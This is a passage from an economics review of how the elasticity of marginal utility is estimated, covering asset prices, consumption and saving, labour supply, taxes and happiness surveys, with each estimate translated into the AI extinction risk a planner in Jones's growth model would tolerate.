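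These are the most plausible estimates from share prices, but they depend on very few events. The ten worst contractions on Barro's list all took place during the Second World War, and with a γ of 4 they account for about 85 percent of the premium that disasters produce. Germany and Greece alone account for more than a third. The estimates therefore assume that investors in New York thought their own country was as likely to suffer such a collapse as the average country among the 35. If they thought it less likely, γ would have to be higher.

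The estimate also comes from the wrong part of the utility curve for a planner considering AI. It measures how much more a dollar is worth to people who have lost between a sixth and two thirds of their income, but the planner needs to know how much less it is worth to people with ten times today's income. Applying the estimate to them relies on the isoelastic formula, which assumes that the elasticity is the same at every income.

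### Habits

People may care less about how much they consume than about how far it exceeds what they are used to. If x is the habitual level, utility becomes

u = (c − x)^(1−γ) / (1−γ),

and relative risk aversion becomes γ × c / (c − x). When habit takes up 90 percent of consumption, someone with a γ of 2 dislikes small gambles as much as someone with a γ of 20 and no habit, because a 5 percent loss of consumption removes half of what they have above x.

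In the best-known model of this kind, which John Campbell and John Cochrane published in 1999, γ is 2 and habit is normally about 6 percent below consumption. That makes relative risk aversion about 35 in ordinary times and higher in recessions, when consumption falls towards habit. Mehra grants that the model matches the data on consumption and asset returns, but he questions whether investors' risk aversion varies that much.

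If the model is right, a planner comparing today's consumption with ten times as much should use the γ of 2 rather than the risk aversion of 35 inferred from share prices, because habits adjust as people get richer. Suppose that the habit x always ends up at 94 percent of consumption c. The surplus is then 0.06c and utility is a constant times c^(1−γ), so the elasticity of marginal utility is γ.

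Some versions of the model replace a person's own past consumption with other people's consumption, which could make growth look much less attractive. If only relative consumption mattered, growth that made everyone richer at the same rate would add no utility, and we could not tell this from the value of γ.

The long-run risk model of Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron attributes the equity premium to investors' fear of small but lasting changes in growth. It requires a relative risk aversion of about 10 and a ψ of about 1.5, a combination that isoelastic utility does not allow.

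### How much of the premium is payment for risk

All of these estimates assume that the premium is as large as it looks and that it compensates investors for bearing risk. The measured premium varies considerably by period. Mehra reports 4.1 percentage points for the United States between 1802 and 1998, 6.9 for 1889 to 2000, and 7.8 for 1947 to 2000. The premium was 4.6 points in Britain after the Second World War and 3.3 points in Japan between 1970 and 1999. A smaller premium would not remove the puzzle. If investors had expected a premium of only 3 points, the covariance of 0.0024 would still imply a γ of about 12.

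Some of the high return on shares after the war may have been a windfall rather than a reward for risk. According to Mehra, Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott argued that lower income taxes and new ways of sheltering income from tax doubled share prices between 1960 and 2000. Others have suggested that the return on safe debt is low because people can use it almost like money. Mehra doubts that, since large institutions own most Treasury bills and don't use them as a substitute for a bank balance. He and two co-authors put more weight on borrowing limits. Young people would like to own shares, because their future wages don't depend much on the stock market, but they can't borrow enough to buy them. The buyers are therefore mostly middle-aged people, who demand a higher return because their retirement income does depend on the market.

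*The Equity Premium Puzzle* (Mehra, 2007), a longer review, concluded that the premium is not a reward for bearing risk that investors cannot diversify away. If Mehra is right, dividing the premium by a covariance doesn't measure investors' γ.

Economists still disagree about which explanation is correct, and the explanations imply different values of γ. A planner could reasonably conclude that γ is probably above 1, since the disaster and habit models both need values of 2 or more, but the explanations give little basis for choosing between 2 and 4. Values of 10 and higher have much weaker support than their popularity suggests. *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2022) found that 10 was the most common choice in 200 studies that assume a value for relative risk aversion, although its own pooled estimate for finance is between 2 and 7. Many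 of those studies simply cite Mehra and Prescott, who had picked 10 as the highest value they would consider.

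## Estimates from saving and consumption over time

Economists can also estimate γ without using share prices, by measuring how much consumption people postpone when interest rates rise. This response gives ψ. Under isoelastic utility, γ is 1/ψ, so a strong response implies a low γ. Estimates of ψ range from below zero to above 2.

### The regression

Taking logarithms of the consumption Euler equation gives

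log c₁ − log c₀ = k + ψ × r + surprise.

The left side is consumption growth between two years. On the right, r is the real interest rate that people expected when they chose c₀, and k is a constant that covers impatience and caution about the future. The surprise is the effect of news that arrived in between. Economists regress consumption growth on the expected interest rate, and the slope is their estimate of ψ. When the interest rate rises by two percentage points, a household that consumes $40,000 a year will plan to raise next year's consumption relative to this year's by about $800 if ψ is 1, but by only $80 if ψ is 0.1.

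The slope equals ψ only if interest rates move for reasons unrelated to people's spending plans, and often the two are related. If people expect a boom, they borrow against their future income and push interest rates up. Consumption then grows quickly because the boom arrives, so the slope is positive even if nobody responds to interest rates. A recession scare pushes the slope down, because people cut spending today, which raises later consumption growth, while their extra saving lowers interest rates.

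The usual remedy is an instrument, a variable that predicts the interest rate but has no other connection with consumption growth. Most studies use past interest rates, inflation and consumption, but these predict real interest rates rather poorly. When an instrument predicts poorly, the estimate becomes the ratio of two small, noisy numbers and can take almost any value.

### American aggregates

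The best-known low estimate comes from *Intertemporal Substitution in Consumption* (Hall, 1988), which found no strong evidence in twentieth-century American data that ψ is above zero. The working-paper version, *Real Interest and Consumption* (Hall, 1985), compares five-year averages between 1921 and 1983. In most of these periods consumption grew by a little under 3 percent a year, while the after-tax real return on Treasury bills varied from −5 to +5 percent.

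Earlier researchers had found much higher values of ψ, and Hall traced the difference to the timing of their instruments. Consumption figures are averages over a month, a quarter or a year. If good news arrives in July and people spend more from then on, this year's average includes only half of the increase, and the other half appears as growth between this year and next. This year's data therefore help to predict next year's growth whatever happens to interest rates, which makes them invalid as instruments. Using Lars Hansen and Kenneth Singleton's instruments, Hall estimated ψ at 1.34 from monthly data for 1959 to 1978, and at 0.67 when he extended the data to 1983. Dropping the most recent change in consumption from the instruments lowered the estimate to 0.21, with a standard error of 0.37.

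In annual data going back to 1924, Hall estimated ψ at −0.46. Taken literally, this means that people spend sooner when the reward for waiting rises, which the theory rules out. The estimate was negative before the war and positive after it, so the Depression probably explains much of the result, because falling prices raised real interest rates just as consumption collapsed. Hall concluded that ψ may be zero and is probably not above 0.2, which implies a γ of at least 5. Havranek (2013), in *Publication Bias in Measuring Intertemporal Substitution*, found that negative estimates are published less often than they should be, so other researchers seem to have been less willing to publish them.

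A low ψ in aggregate data could also mean that many people have no choice about when to spend. Someone with no savings who can't borrow will spend each month's pay whatever the interest rate is. Campbell and Mankiw (1989), in *Consumption, Income, and Interest Rates*, argued that aggregate data look as if half of consumers spend their current income and the other half plan ahead but are extremely reluctant to shift consumption between years. Borrowing limits would therefore explain part of Hall's result, but the planners in this account still have a low ψ and a high γ.

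### Household data

Household surveys let researchers separate people who have savings from people who don't. Annette Vissing-Jørgensen did this in 2002 with the Consumer Expenditure Survey, which follows the spending of thousands of American families. She estimated ψ at 0.3 to 0.4 for households that own shares and 0.8 to 1 for households that own bonds, and found much lower values for households with neither. Her estimates imply a γ of 2.5 to 3.3 for shareholders and 1 to 1.25 for bondholders. The Euler equation doesn't apply to people who hold no assets, so the low values for the remaining households are not evidence of a high γ.

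The gap between shareholders and bondholders is harder to explain. The two groups overlap, and a person who owns both kinds of asset can't have two values of γ, so the estimate evidently depends on which return the researcher puts into the equation. Later economists have picked from these results rather freely. Havranek lists values that economists have assumed for ψ, and quotes one paper that cites Vissing-Jørgensen in support of 0.5 and two that cite her for values above 1.

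Household data do not solve the problem of two-way causation either. Families differ in what they spend, but most of the variation in interest rates comes from changes over time that affect everyone at once. Gruber (2006), in *A Tax-Based Estimate of the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution*, reviews studies that follow people born in the same years and puts their typical ψ at around 0.75, which implies a γ of about 1.3. He objects that these studies use past interest rates as instruments. If people's taste for saving changes slowly, it affects both past and present interest rates as well as consumption growth.

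### Taxes and pension plans

Two people who earn the same interest keep different amounts of it if their tax rates differ. Gruber used these differences to estimate ψ from American spending data for 1980 to 2001. Tax rates depend on income, and income depends partly on past saving, so he predicted each household's income from characteristics such as age and education and calculated its tax rate from the prediction. He also controlled for the year, the state, and 100 separate income levels for each type of tax return. The remaining differences in tax rates came from changes in tax law that affected some kinds of household more than others.

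Gruber's tax method gave estimates of ψ of 2.0 with the return on Treasury bills and 2.2 with a broader measure of returns. When he used past interest rates as instruments on the same households, the estimates were 2.6 and 0.33, so the tax method is at least less sensitive to the measure of returns. A ψ of 2 implies a γ of 0.5. At that value, Jones's planner would accept almost any risk of extinction in return for permanent 10 percent growth.

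The result is too imprecise to support such a conclusion, since Gruber could not rule out a ψ of around 0.75. The estimate may also be biased upward. With a higher tax rate, the government absorbs more of the ups and downs in a family's income, so the family needs less precautionary saving and its consumption grows more slowly. The regression would count this slower growth as a response to interest. Gruber checked for this by adding the tax rate on wages, which should capture most of this insurance, and the estimate barely changed.

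The return on saving also varies because many American employers add money to what workers save in a 401(k) pension plan. *The Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution* (Engelhardt and Kumar, 2008) used this variation to estimate ψ at 0.74, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.37 to 1.21. That implies a γ of 1.35, with an interval from 0.8 to 2.7. In Jones's model of a one-time risk, a planner with a γ of 2.7 would accept about a 2 percent chance of extinction for 10 percent growth, while one with a γ of 0.8 would accept more than 80 percent.

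### Jumps in British mortgage rates

The British mortgage market provides the most convincing variation in interest rates. Mortgage rates there jump when the loan exceeds 60, 70, 75, 80 or 85 percent of the value of the house, and the higher rate applies to the whole loan. Most borrowers refinance every two to five years, when an initial low rate runs out, and decide again how much to borrow against the same house. If they borrow less to stay below a threshold, they have less to spend now and more later.

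*Estimating the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution Using Mortgage Notches* (Best, Cloyne and colleagues, 2018; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2020) covers more than 550,000 such loans from 2008 to 2014. The team calculated what each household would have owed if it had carried its old debt forward, adjusted this for the extra borrowing typical of households away from the thresholds, and compared the result with actual loans. Far more loans than expected were just below each threshold, and fewer than expected were just above. On average, households were willing to reduce their borrowing by about 2 percent of their house's value to avoid a quarter-point jump in their interest rate.

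This response is small relative to the reward for it. For a £200,000 house and a threshold of 75 percent, borrowing £4,000 less lowers the rate on the remaining £150,000, which saves about £375 a year. That is a return of more than 9 percent a year on the £4,000, on top of the ordinary mortgage interest saved. People who were willing to shift consumption over time would have given up much more than £4,000 for such a return. In a simulation with a ψ of 1, borrowers skip several thresholds to get lower rates, and nobody borrows more than 70 percent of the value of their house except exactly at a threshold. Real borrowers did not behave this way. Best and colleagues estimated values of ψ from 0.03 to 0.18 at the different thresholds, with an average of about 0.1, which implies a γ of about 10.

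Inattention could produce the same pattern, and some borrowers clearly were inattentive. A household just above the 80 percent threshold, for example, could have saved roughly £3,000 in interest by paying in £200. About 30 percent of the borrowers who should have avoided the narrow band above a threshold stayed in it. Best and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that the same share of borrowers further above a threshold also ignored it. If every household that failed to move was inattentive, ψ would be about 0.3 and γ about 3.3. A more elaborate model with uncertain incomes, savings accounts and Epstein–Zin preferences again gave a ψ of about 0.1.

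With a γ of 10, the planner in Jones's model would accept at most a 1 in 700 chance of extinction in return for 10 percent growth. But using the mortgage estimate this way is a problem because it describes how people react over the few years until they next refinance, when much of their spending is hard to change. A family with school-age children and a car loan may be unable to cut back this year to spend more later, but would still benefit greatly from being permanently richer.

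### Asking people about their plans

In all these studies the researcher has to infer what people expected, but the New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations asks them directly. *Subjective intertemporal substitution* (Crump, Eusepi and colleagues, 2022) uses the survey to compare people's planned spending growth with the real interest rate they expected. It estimates ψ at about 0.5, which implies a γ of 2. The first version of the paper, from 2015, reported about 0.8, and slightly above 1 for people with high incomes. The revision raised the implied γ from 1.25 to 2, and in Jones's model that change alone cuts the tolerated risk from 17 percent to 5 percent. *Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution in the Euro Area* (Marenčák and Nghiem, 2024) takes the same approach with a European survey.

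The American survey also contains evidence against the theory behind the regression. Under that theory, a person who plans ahead has already accounted for an expected pay rise, so it shouldn't affect how fast they plan to increase their spending. But planned spending followed expected income, even among households that had no serious trouble getting cash. If these households don't behave as the Euler equation predicts, it's unclear what the slope measures.

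### Splitting money between dates in the laboratory

Experimenters can avoid the problem of two-way causation by setting the interest rate themselves. Andreoni and Sprenger (2012), in *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets*, asked people to divide a sum of money between an earlier and a later payment, with interest on the later part. Someone whose marginal utility falls quickly will split the money fairly evenly, while someone with a γ of zero will put it all on whichever date gives more after allowing for impatience. According to Science of Behavior Change's *Convex Time Budgets* (2017), each participant made 45 of these choices. The earlier payment came 0, 7 or 35 days after the experiment and the later one 35, 70 or 98 days after that, at annual interest rates from zero to over 1,000 percent.

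Andreoni and Sprenger found that utility was only slightly curved, with a γ of roughly 0.1. This can't be the γ that matters for large changes in living standards. An extra $20 is 0.05% of what an average American consumes in a year, so even with a γ of 2 it lowers the value of the next dollar by only 0.1%. Participants also didn't have to spend the money on the day they received it. Anyone with some savings could take whichever payment was larger without changing what they consumed. Their choices would then reflect how they think about small payments over at most 19 weeks, and would contain almost no information about how they value consumption.

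### Averaging ψ or averaging γ

Suppose two equally credible studies find a ψ of 0.1 and a ψ of 1. The average ψ is 0.55, which implies a γ of 1.8. But if we convert each ψ to a γ before averaging, we get 10 and 1, which average 5.5. This is three times as large, because the inverse of a small number is large. The table also shows the risk of extinction that the planner in Jones's one-time model would accept for 10 percent growth.

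| | ψ | γ | Tolerated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 0.1 | 10 | 0.14% |
| Second study | 1 | 1 | 36% |
| Average the ψ values, then invert | 0.55 | 1.8 | 6% |
| Invert, then average the γ values | 0.18 | 5.5 | 0.5% |

The same difficulty arises within a single study, because small errors in a ψ close to zero produce large errors in γ. Hall used economists' forecasts of share prices to estimate ψ at 0.066, with a standard error of 0.05, which implies a γ of 15. If the true ψ is two standard errors higher, γ is only 6, and if it is two standard errors lower, ψ is negative and γ has no meaningful value.

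Regressing interest rates on consumption growth estimates γ directly, without inverting an estimate of ψ. The result should equal the inverse of the ψ from the original regression, but the usual methods often found a ψ well below 1 and a γ close to 1. Motohiro Yogo showed in 2004 that weak instruments could explain the contradiction. Using methods that allow for weak instruments, he found that ψ was below 1 and not clearly different from zero in eleven rich countries.

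A planner who can't tell which of the two studies is right should calculate welfare under each γ and average the results, rather than use either average of γ. In Jones's units, which give a year of life today the same value under both, welfare without AI is 350 if γ is 1 and 305 if γ is 10. With AI, it is 550 or 305.4. The averages are 327.5 without AI and 427.7 with it, so the planner would accept up to a 23 percent chance of extinction, far more than under either average of γ. Almost all of the possible gain comes from the case in which γ is 1, so even a fairly small probability of that case would dominate the decision.

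## Estimates from labour supply and income tax schedules

People's working hours also provide evidence about γ. Someone whose marginal utility falls quickly has little use for more money once they live comfortably, so a windfall should make them work much less. Most people cut their hours only moderately after a windfall, so estimates of γ from labour supply are fairly low, mostly between 0.5 and 2. Income tax schedules give values between 1 and 2, but only if governments set taxes in a particular way.

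### Deriving γ from working hours

Consider someone who works l hours at a take-home wage of w and has unearned income of y, for example from savings. They consume c = y + w × l. They will add hours until the pay for the last one is worth exactly as much to them as the effort it costs:

w × u′(c) = e(l),

where e(l) is the effort cost of one more hour, measured in utility.

If their unearned income rises, u′(c) falls, an hour's pay is worth less to them, and they work less. But a small fall in hours could mean either that γ is low or that their hours are hard to change. Chetty (2006), in *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, separates the two by bringing in a second response: how much more people work when their wage rises and they lose just enough other income to be no better off overall. Economists call this the compensated response. Differentiating the condition above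 gives

response of hours to unearned income = w × u″(c) / D

compensated response of hours to the wage = u′(c) / D,

where D = e′(l) − w² × u″(c). Rigid hours make D large, which shrinks both responses in the same proportion. Dividing one by the other removes D, and since u″(c)/u′(c) equals −γ/c,

γ = −(c/w) × (response of hours to unearned income) / (compensated response of hours to the wage).

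Suppose someone works 1,500 hours a year for $20 an hour after tax and has $10,000 of unearned income, and so consumes $40,000. An extra $1,000 of unearned income a year makes them work 10 fewer hours, or 0.01 hours per dollar. A compensated wage rise of $1 an hour makes them work 20 more hours. Then γ is (40,000/20) × 0.01/20 = 1. If the extra $1,000 made them work 20 fewer hours, γ would be 2.

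If the wage of a person with no unearned income rises by 1 percent, an hour's work buys 1 percent more, but each dollar is worth γ percent less to them because they are richer. They will work more if γ is below 1 and less if it is above 1. Most studies find that lasting wage rises don't reduce hours by much, so γ can't be far above 1.

### Chetty's estimates and upper bound

Chetty applied the formula to 33 sets of published estimates and found an average γ of 0.71, with a range from 0.15 to 1.78. The averages differ by type of evidence:

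| Evidence | γ if work doesn't affect the value of consumption | γ if it affects it as much as Chetty thinks possible |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Whether people work at all | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Taxable earnings after tax reforms | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Long-run trends and comparisons between countries | 1.37 | 1.95 |
| All 33 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

The overall averages give a lot of weight to one survey of the literature, which supplies 20 of the 33 sets. Chetty enters the average of those 20 sets 20 times, and counting it once raises the overall figures to about 0.8 and 1.2. Differences of this size matter a great deal in Jones's model of a one-time risk. At 0.71, the planner would accept almost any risk of extinction for permanent 10 percent growth, and at 0.97 they would accept a 41 percent risk.

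The last column allows for people getting more out of consumption when they work, perhaps because they drive to work and eat lunch out. A higher wage could then keep people working long hours even if γ is high, and the simple formula would underestimate γ. To find out how strong this effect is, Chetty looked at what happens when people stop working for reasons outside their control. Consumption falls by less than 10 percent after a job loss, and one study found no fall among people who had savings, so most of the drop seems to come from a shortage of cash. Long-term disability and retirement reduce spending by similar amounts, and Chetty takes 15 percent as the most that stopping work entirely could plausibly reduce consumption. In the example above, a reduction of that size would raise the estimate of γ from 1 to 1.25.

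Choices between work and leisure show only which combinations a person prefers, and utility functions with very different values of γ can produce the same ranking. Chetty chooses between these functions using people's consumption in and out of work, assuming that people maximise expected utility when they face a risk of losing their job. His estimates therefore depend on expected utility theory, just as the estimates from share prices do.

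Chetty concludes that γ can't be much above 2. Unearned income in the United States is about half of labour income, which implies a γ of 1.5 if a lasting wage rise leaves hours unchanged. For γ to be 2, the effect of a wage rise that makes people work less because they are richer would have to be a third stronger than the effect that makes them work more because each hour pays better. Chetty considers this the most extreme ratio that the evidence allows. But he reaches 2 by assuming that work doesn't affect the value of consumption. Combining the extreme ratio with the 15 percent effect would raise γ to 2.6 by his calculations, and two of his estimates from comparisons between countries are 2.25 and 2.3 once he includes that effect. An upper limit of about 2.5 seems safer, and at that limit the planner in Jones's model would tolerate a risk of about 3 percent.

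Even 2.5 is far below the γ of about 25 that the usual calculation gets from the equity premium. Part of the explanation may be that people can't easily adjust some of their spending, as Chetty (2004) argues in *Consumption Commitments, Unemployment Durations, and Local Risk Aversion*. A family with a mortgage that loses a tenth of its income will usually stay in its house and take the whole loss out of food, clothes and holidays, so it will be very cautious about moderate risks. If it lost half its income, it would move and could then spread the loss over everything it buys. People with such commitments are therefore more averse to moderate risks than to large ones. The labour supply estimates are closer to the γ for large changes, so a planner considering a permanent and very large rise in consumption should give them more weight.

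### Lottery winners

The response to unearned income is hard to measure because people with large savings differ from others in many ways besides their savings. Lotteries come close to an experiment. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) compares about 200,000 Swedish lottery players who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts. Winners' annual earnings immediately fell by about 1.1 percent of the prize and stayed lower for more than a decade. Cesarini and colleagues use a model to estimate that, over the rest of their life, the average winner gives up 8 cents of take-home pay for each dollar won. The figure is 17 cents for a 20-year-old and 4 cents for a 60-year-old, who has fewer working years left.

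American lottery winners react much more strongly. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) uses tax records to compare people who had just won a state lottery with people who would win one later. It converts each prize into yearly income by spreading it over the winner's remaining lifetime. For each extra dollar a year, households earned 52 cents less and paid 11 cents less tax on their earnings, so their take-home pay fell by about 42 cents. Their consumption rose by 58 cents.

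To turn these numbers into γ, we also need the compensated response to wages, which we can't estimate from lotteries. Cesarini and colleagues cite a review by Michael Keane in which a compensated wage rise of 1 percent increases hours by 0.31 percent on average. In the table, we use this elasticity, a lower one and a higher one, and we assume that people consume one and a half times what they earn, as in Chetty's calculations for the American economy.

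| Winners | Take-home pay given up per extra dollar | γ if the elasticity is 0.2 | γ if it is 0.31 | γ if it is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, average | $0.08 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Sweden, aged 20 | $0.17 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| US, poorest quarter | $0.27 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| US, average | $0.42 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| US, richest quarter | $0.50 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

With Keane's average, γ is 2 using the American figure and 0.4 using the Swedish one. The American γ is probably somewhat too high, because it is based on a ratio of consumption to take-home earnings of 1.5. Before they won, the American winners consumed only about 10 to 15 percent more than their take-home earnings, and using that ratio instead lowers γ to about 1.5.

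The Swedish figure is probably too low. If Swedish employees have little choice over their hours, they will respond weakly to both wages and windfalls, so combining their small response to windfalls with an international average response to wages underestimates γ. Cesarini and colleagues report a compensated elasticity of 0.1 for Sweden, and using it would raise γ to about 1.2. But this result is circular, because they obtained the elasticity from a model with nearly logarithmic utility, which already sets γ at about 1.1 for a person with a typical income.

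Golosov and colleagues found that earnings fall less among European winners than among American winners, even when earnings and prizes are measured the same way. They also argue that earlier American studies understated the response, because these studies missed some of the fall in earnings and overstated how much the winners gained. Chetty used one of those studies for his estimates from taxable earnings, which are among his lowest.

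The largest prizes provide the least information about γ. Americans who won between $30,000 and $300,000 reduced their yearly earnings by more than $5.50 for each $100 won, but those who won over $1 million reduced them by less than $1. People who have stopped working can't reduce their hours any further, however little they value extra money.

### The long decline in working hours

Over the twentieth century, hours worked in the United States fell by about 25 percent while real hourly wages rose roughly eightfold, according to Casey Mulligan's figures, which Chetty uses. This suggests a γ above 1, and it is the only labour supply evidence that covers a rise in living standards comparable to the one a planner might expect from AI.

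Economists who study long-run growth often assume that hours worked stay constant as wages grow, which under the simplest preferences requires a γ of 1. In 2020, Timo Boppart and Per Krusell proposed a more general class of preferences that allows hours to fall at a steady rate. The isoelastic formula belongs to this class if the disutility of work does not depend on consumption.

If consumption stayed in a fixed proportion to earnings over the century, it rose by a factor of 8 × 0.75 = 6. An hour's pay bought eight times as much, but each extra unit of consumption was worth only 1/6^γ as much. If γ were 1, the value of an hour's pay would have risen by a third, and people would have wanted to work more. They worked less, so γ must be greater than 1.

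How much higher depends on how easily people change their hours. Let φ (phi) be the percentage by which hours rise when an hour's pay becomes 1 percent more valuable to the worker. If φ is 0.5, a 25 percent cut in hours lowers the effort cost of the last hour to 0.75² = 0.56 of its old level. For the new hours to be the right choice, the value of an hour's pay must have fallen just as much:

8 / 6^γ = 0.56,

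which gives a γ of 1.5. In general, if hours fall by ν (nu) percent for each 1 percent rise in wages,

γ = (1 + ν/φ) / (1 − ν).

Here ν is 0.14, calculated from the logarithms of 0.75 and 8. Cesarini and colleagues report that the US Congressional Budget Office uses values of φ from 0.27 to 0.53. They estimate a value of 0.15 for Sweden.

| φ | γ | Tolerated risk for 10 percent growth |
|---|---|---|
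| 0.15 | 2.23 | 4% |
| 0.27 | 1.76 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 1.48 | 11% |
| 1 | 1.32 | 15% |

Chetty's two highest estimates, 1.74 and 1.78, use the same trend but a different calculation. He divided the 25 percent fall in hours by the 700 percent rise in wages, which gives a response of 0.035, and then doubled it because work may have become less tiring. Logarithms are more accurate for changes this large and give a response of 0.14. Doubling that would raise his estimates to about 2.5 and 2.6. But he also attributed the whole fall in hours to wages, although people's income from capital grew too and gave them another reason to work less. Correcting both points gives a γ of 1.8 or 1.9, close to his original estimates.

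The main weakness of this evidence is that much more than wages changed over the century. Laws and unions shortened the working week, pensions allowed people to retire, and television gave them more to do at home. If these changes would have reduced hours even without higher incomes, γ is lower than the values in the table. Jobs also became more pleasant, which should have made people willing to work longer, and accounting for that would make γ higher. It's hard to say which effect is larger. Still, a γ between about 1.3 and 2.2 fits the decline in hours under fairly ordinary assumptions, while values of 5 or 10 would require hours to be much less flexible than most studies find.

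### Taxes that demand an equal sacrifice

We can estimate γ from income taxes if we assume that governments want everyone to give up the same amount of utility. John Stuart Mill argued for this principle in 1848. If γ is 1, equal sacrifice means that everyone pays the same percentage of their income. If γ is 2 and someone who earns $20,000 pays 10 percent, someone who earns $100,000 has to pay 36 percent, because each dollar is worth much less to them.

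With Y for income and T for the tax on it, equal sacrifice requires

u(Y) − u(Y − T) = k,

where k is the same for everyone. This must remain true as income rises, so

u′(Y) = u′(Y − T) × (1 − marginal rate),

where the marginal rate is the tax on the last dollar. Marginal utility is income to the power −γ, and (Y − T)/Y is 1 minus the average rate. Substituting and taking logarithms gives

γ = ln(1 − marginal rate) / ln(1 − average rate).

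If a person pays 20 percent of their income in tax, and 30 percent on their last dollar, the implied γ is ln 0.7/ln 0.8 ≈ 1.6.

Groom and Maddison (2018), in *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, applied this formula to British taxes between 2000 and 2010, for earnings from just above the tax-free allowance to £1.94 million. They estimated γ at 1.52 when they weighted each income band by its number of taxpayers, and at 1.27 when they weighted all bands equally. Leaving out National Insurance, a payroll tax that once paid mainly for specific benefits, raised the first estimate to 1.63. For a worker on the average production wage, γ averaged 1.45 between 1948 and 2007. Groom and Maddison also report that Evans (2005) found values from 1 in Ireland to 1.79 in Austria across 20 rich countries. In Jones's model, those two values imply tolerating risks of 36 percent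 and 6 percent.

The gap between the weighted and unweighted British estimates comes from the shape of the tax schedule. Under a tax of 20 percent on all income above a tax-free allowance, someone who earns twice the allowance pays 10 percent of their income, which implies a γ of 2.1. Someone who earns ten times the allowance pays 18 percent, which implies a γ of 1.1. No single γ fits this schedule, and the estimate will be higher if it gives more weight to people on ordinary incomes. The implied γ will also exceed 1 at every taxed income, whatever the government believes about marginal utility, and the government might have chosen an allowance and a single rate because they are easy to administer.

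Groom and Maddison also estimated γ for Britain in several other ways. A regression of consumption growth on interest rates gave 1.58. Data on how much insurance people buy when it becomes more expensive gave 2.19. Demand for food gave 3.57, assuming that the pleasure people get from food doesn't depend on what else they buy. The standard error of that estimate was 2.19, so it is of little use. They combined these with the tax estimates and a figure of 1.32 from happiness surveys to get a γ of about 1.5, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.44 to 1.61. The interval excludes the value of 1 that the British Treasury uses for discounting.

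The interval is much too narrow. Groom and Maddison weighted each estimate by its statistical precision, and the tax estimate from 2000 to 2010 has a standard error of only 0.05, which gives it about 85 percent of the total weight. That standard error measures only how closely a single γ fits the tax schedule, and leaves out the much larger uncertainty about whether the government was aiming at equal sacrifice. Without the 2000 to 2010 tax estimate, the combined γ is 1.6 and the interval widens to between 1.38 and 1.82.

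### Taxes that maximise social welfare

Most economists who work on taxation prefer a different theory to equal sacrifice, in which the government aims to maximise social welfare and knows that high taxes make people earn less. If its tax schedule is the best possible, it can't raise welfare by collecting a little more from one group and a little less from another. Economists can then work backwards from the schedule to the weight that the government must place on each group's income.

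Suppose that a small tax rise would take $100 from high earners, but that they would respond by working less or avoiding tax, leaving the government with only $60. A rise that took $100 from middle earners would bring in $80. Each dollar of revenue therefore costs high earners $1.67 and middle earners $1.25. A government content with its tax schedule must regard these losses as equally bad, so it must value a dollar for a high earner at 1.25/1.67, or 75 percent, of a dollar for a middle earner. If high earners have twice the income, and the government values their dollars less only because their marginal utility is lower, then 2^γ is 1/0.75 and γ is about 0.4.

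This method accounts for incentives, which the equal-sacrifice formula leaves out, but it needs reliable estimates of how each group responds to taxes. It also assumes that the government estimated those responses correctly when it set the rates. A government that overestimated how much high earners would respond might tax them lightly, and we would wrongly conclude that it gave their welfare more weight than it did.

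### Social priorities and individual utility

Both methods infer γ from a political decision. The weights in a tax schedule need not match anyone's marginal utility, even if a government sets its taxes perfectly. Hammitt (2026) points out in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals* that a prioritarian government's taxes would also reflect its extra concern for people who are badly off. If γ is 1 but the government gives twice as much importance to a gain in utility for someone with half the income, its taxes will look like those of a utilitarian government with a γ of 2. A planner who took γ from those taxes would tolerate far less risk from AI than one who used the true γ of 1.

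Lobbying and elections distort the weights further. A party that needs the votes of middle earners may tax them lightly without any view on how much a dollar is worth to them. British estimates of the elasticity at the average production wage fell sharply in the years after the Second World War, because the gap between marginal and average tax rates narrowed. People's marginal utility can hardly have changed that quickly, so the fall must have come from tax policy.

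Frank Cowell and Karen Gardiner defended the method in 1999 by arguing that governments have to justify their taxes to voters, so the values behind those taxes deserve some weight in other public decisions. Evans (2008), in *The marginal social valuation of income for the UK*, likewise describes his measures as based on "revealed social values". Those values are a reasonable basis for deciding how much more a benefit should count when it goes to a poor household. But the planner in Jones's model has to know how much better life becomes when everyone gets richer, and a country's tax rates reveal very little about that.

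## Estimates from happiness surveys, hypothetical gambles and expert polls

Economists can also estimate γ by asking people questions. In happiness surveys, the difference between how rich and poor people rate their lives implies a γ of about 1.25. Questions about hypothetical gambles over lifetime income give a typical γ of about 6, though it varies greatly between people. In a survey of experts on discounting, the median answer for the right value was 1.

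### Fitting γ to reported happiness

Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, used about 212,000 answers to six surveys covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. They preferred happiness data to evidence from choices because people choose according to how they expect to feel, and those expectations are often wrong.

The surveys ask people how happy they are, or how satisfied they are with their lives, and Layard and colleagues converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 10. They then assumed that

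happiness = a × (y^(1−γ) − 1) / (1−γ) + effects of other circumstances + error,

where y is household income and a is the strength of the effect of income, which can differ between countries and years. The other circumstances include age, sex, education, marriage and employment. Layard and colleagues tried values of γ from 0 to 3 and kept the one that fitted the answers best.

Suppose raising a household's income from $20,000 to $40,000 adds 0.5 points of happiness. The next doubling, to $80,000, adds 0.5 points if γ is 1, 0.42 if γ is 1.26, and 0.25 if γ is 2. These differences are small compared with the variation in happiness between people on the same income, so the method needs very large samples.

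| Survey | Answers | γ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey (US) | 17,603 | 1.20 | 0.91–1.48 |
| World Values Survey | 37,288 | 1.25 | 1.05–1.45 |
| European Social Survey | 26,687 | 1.34 | 1.12–1.55 |
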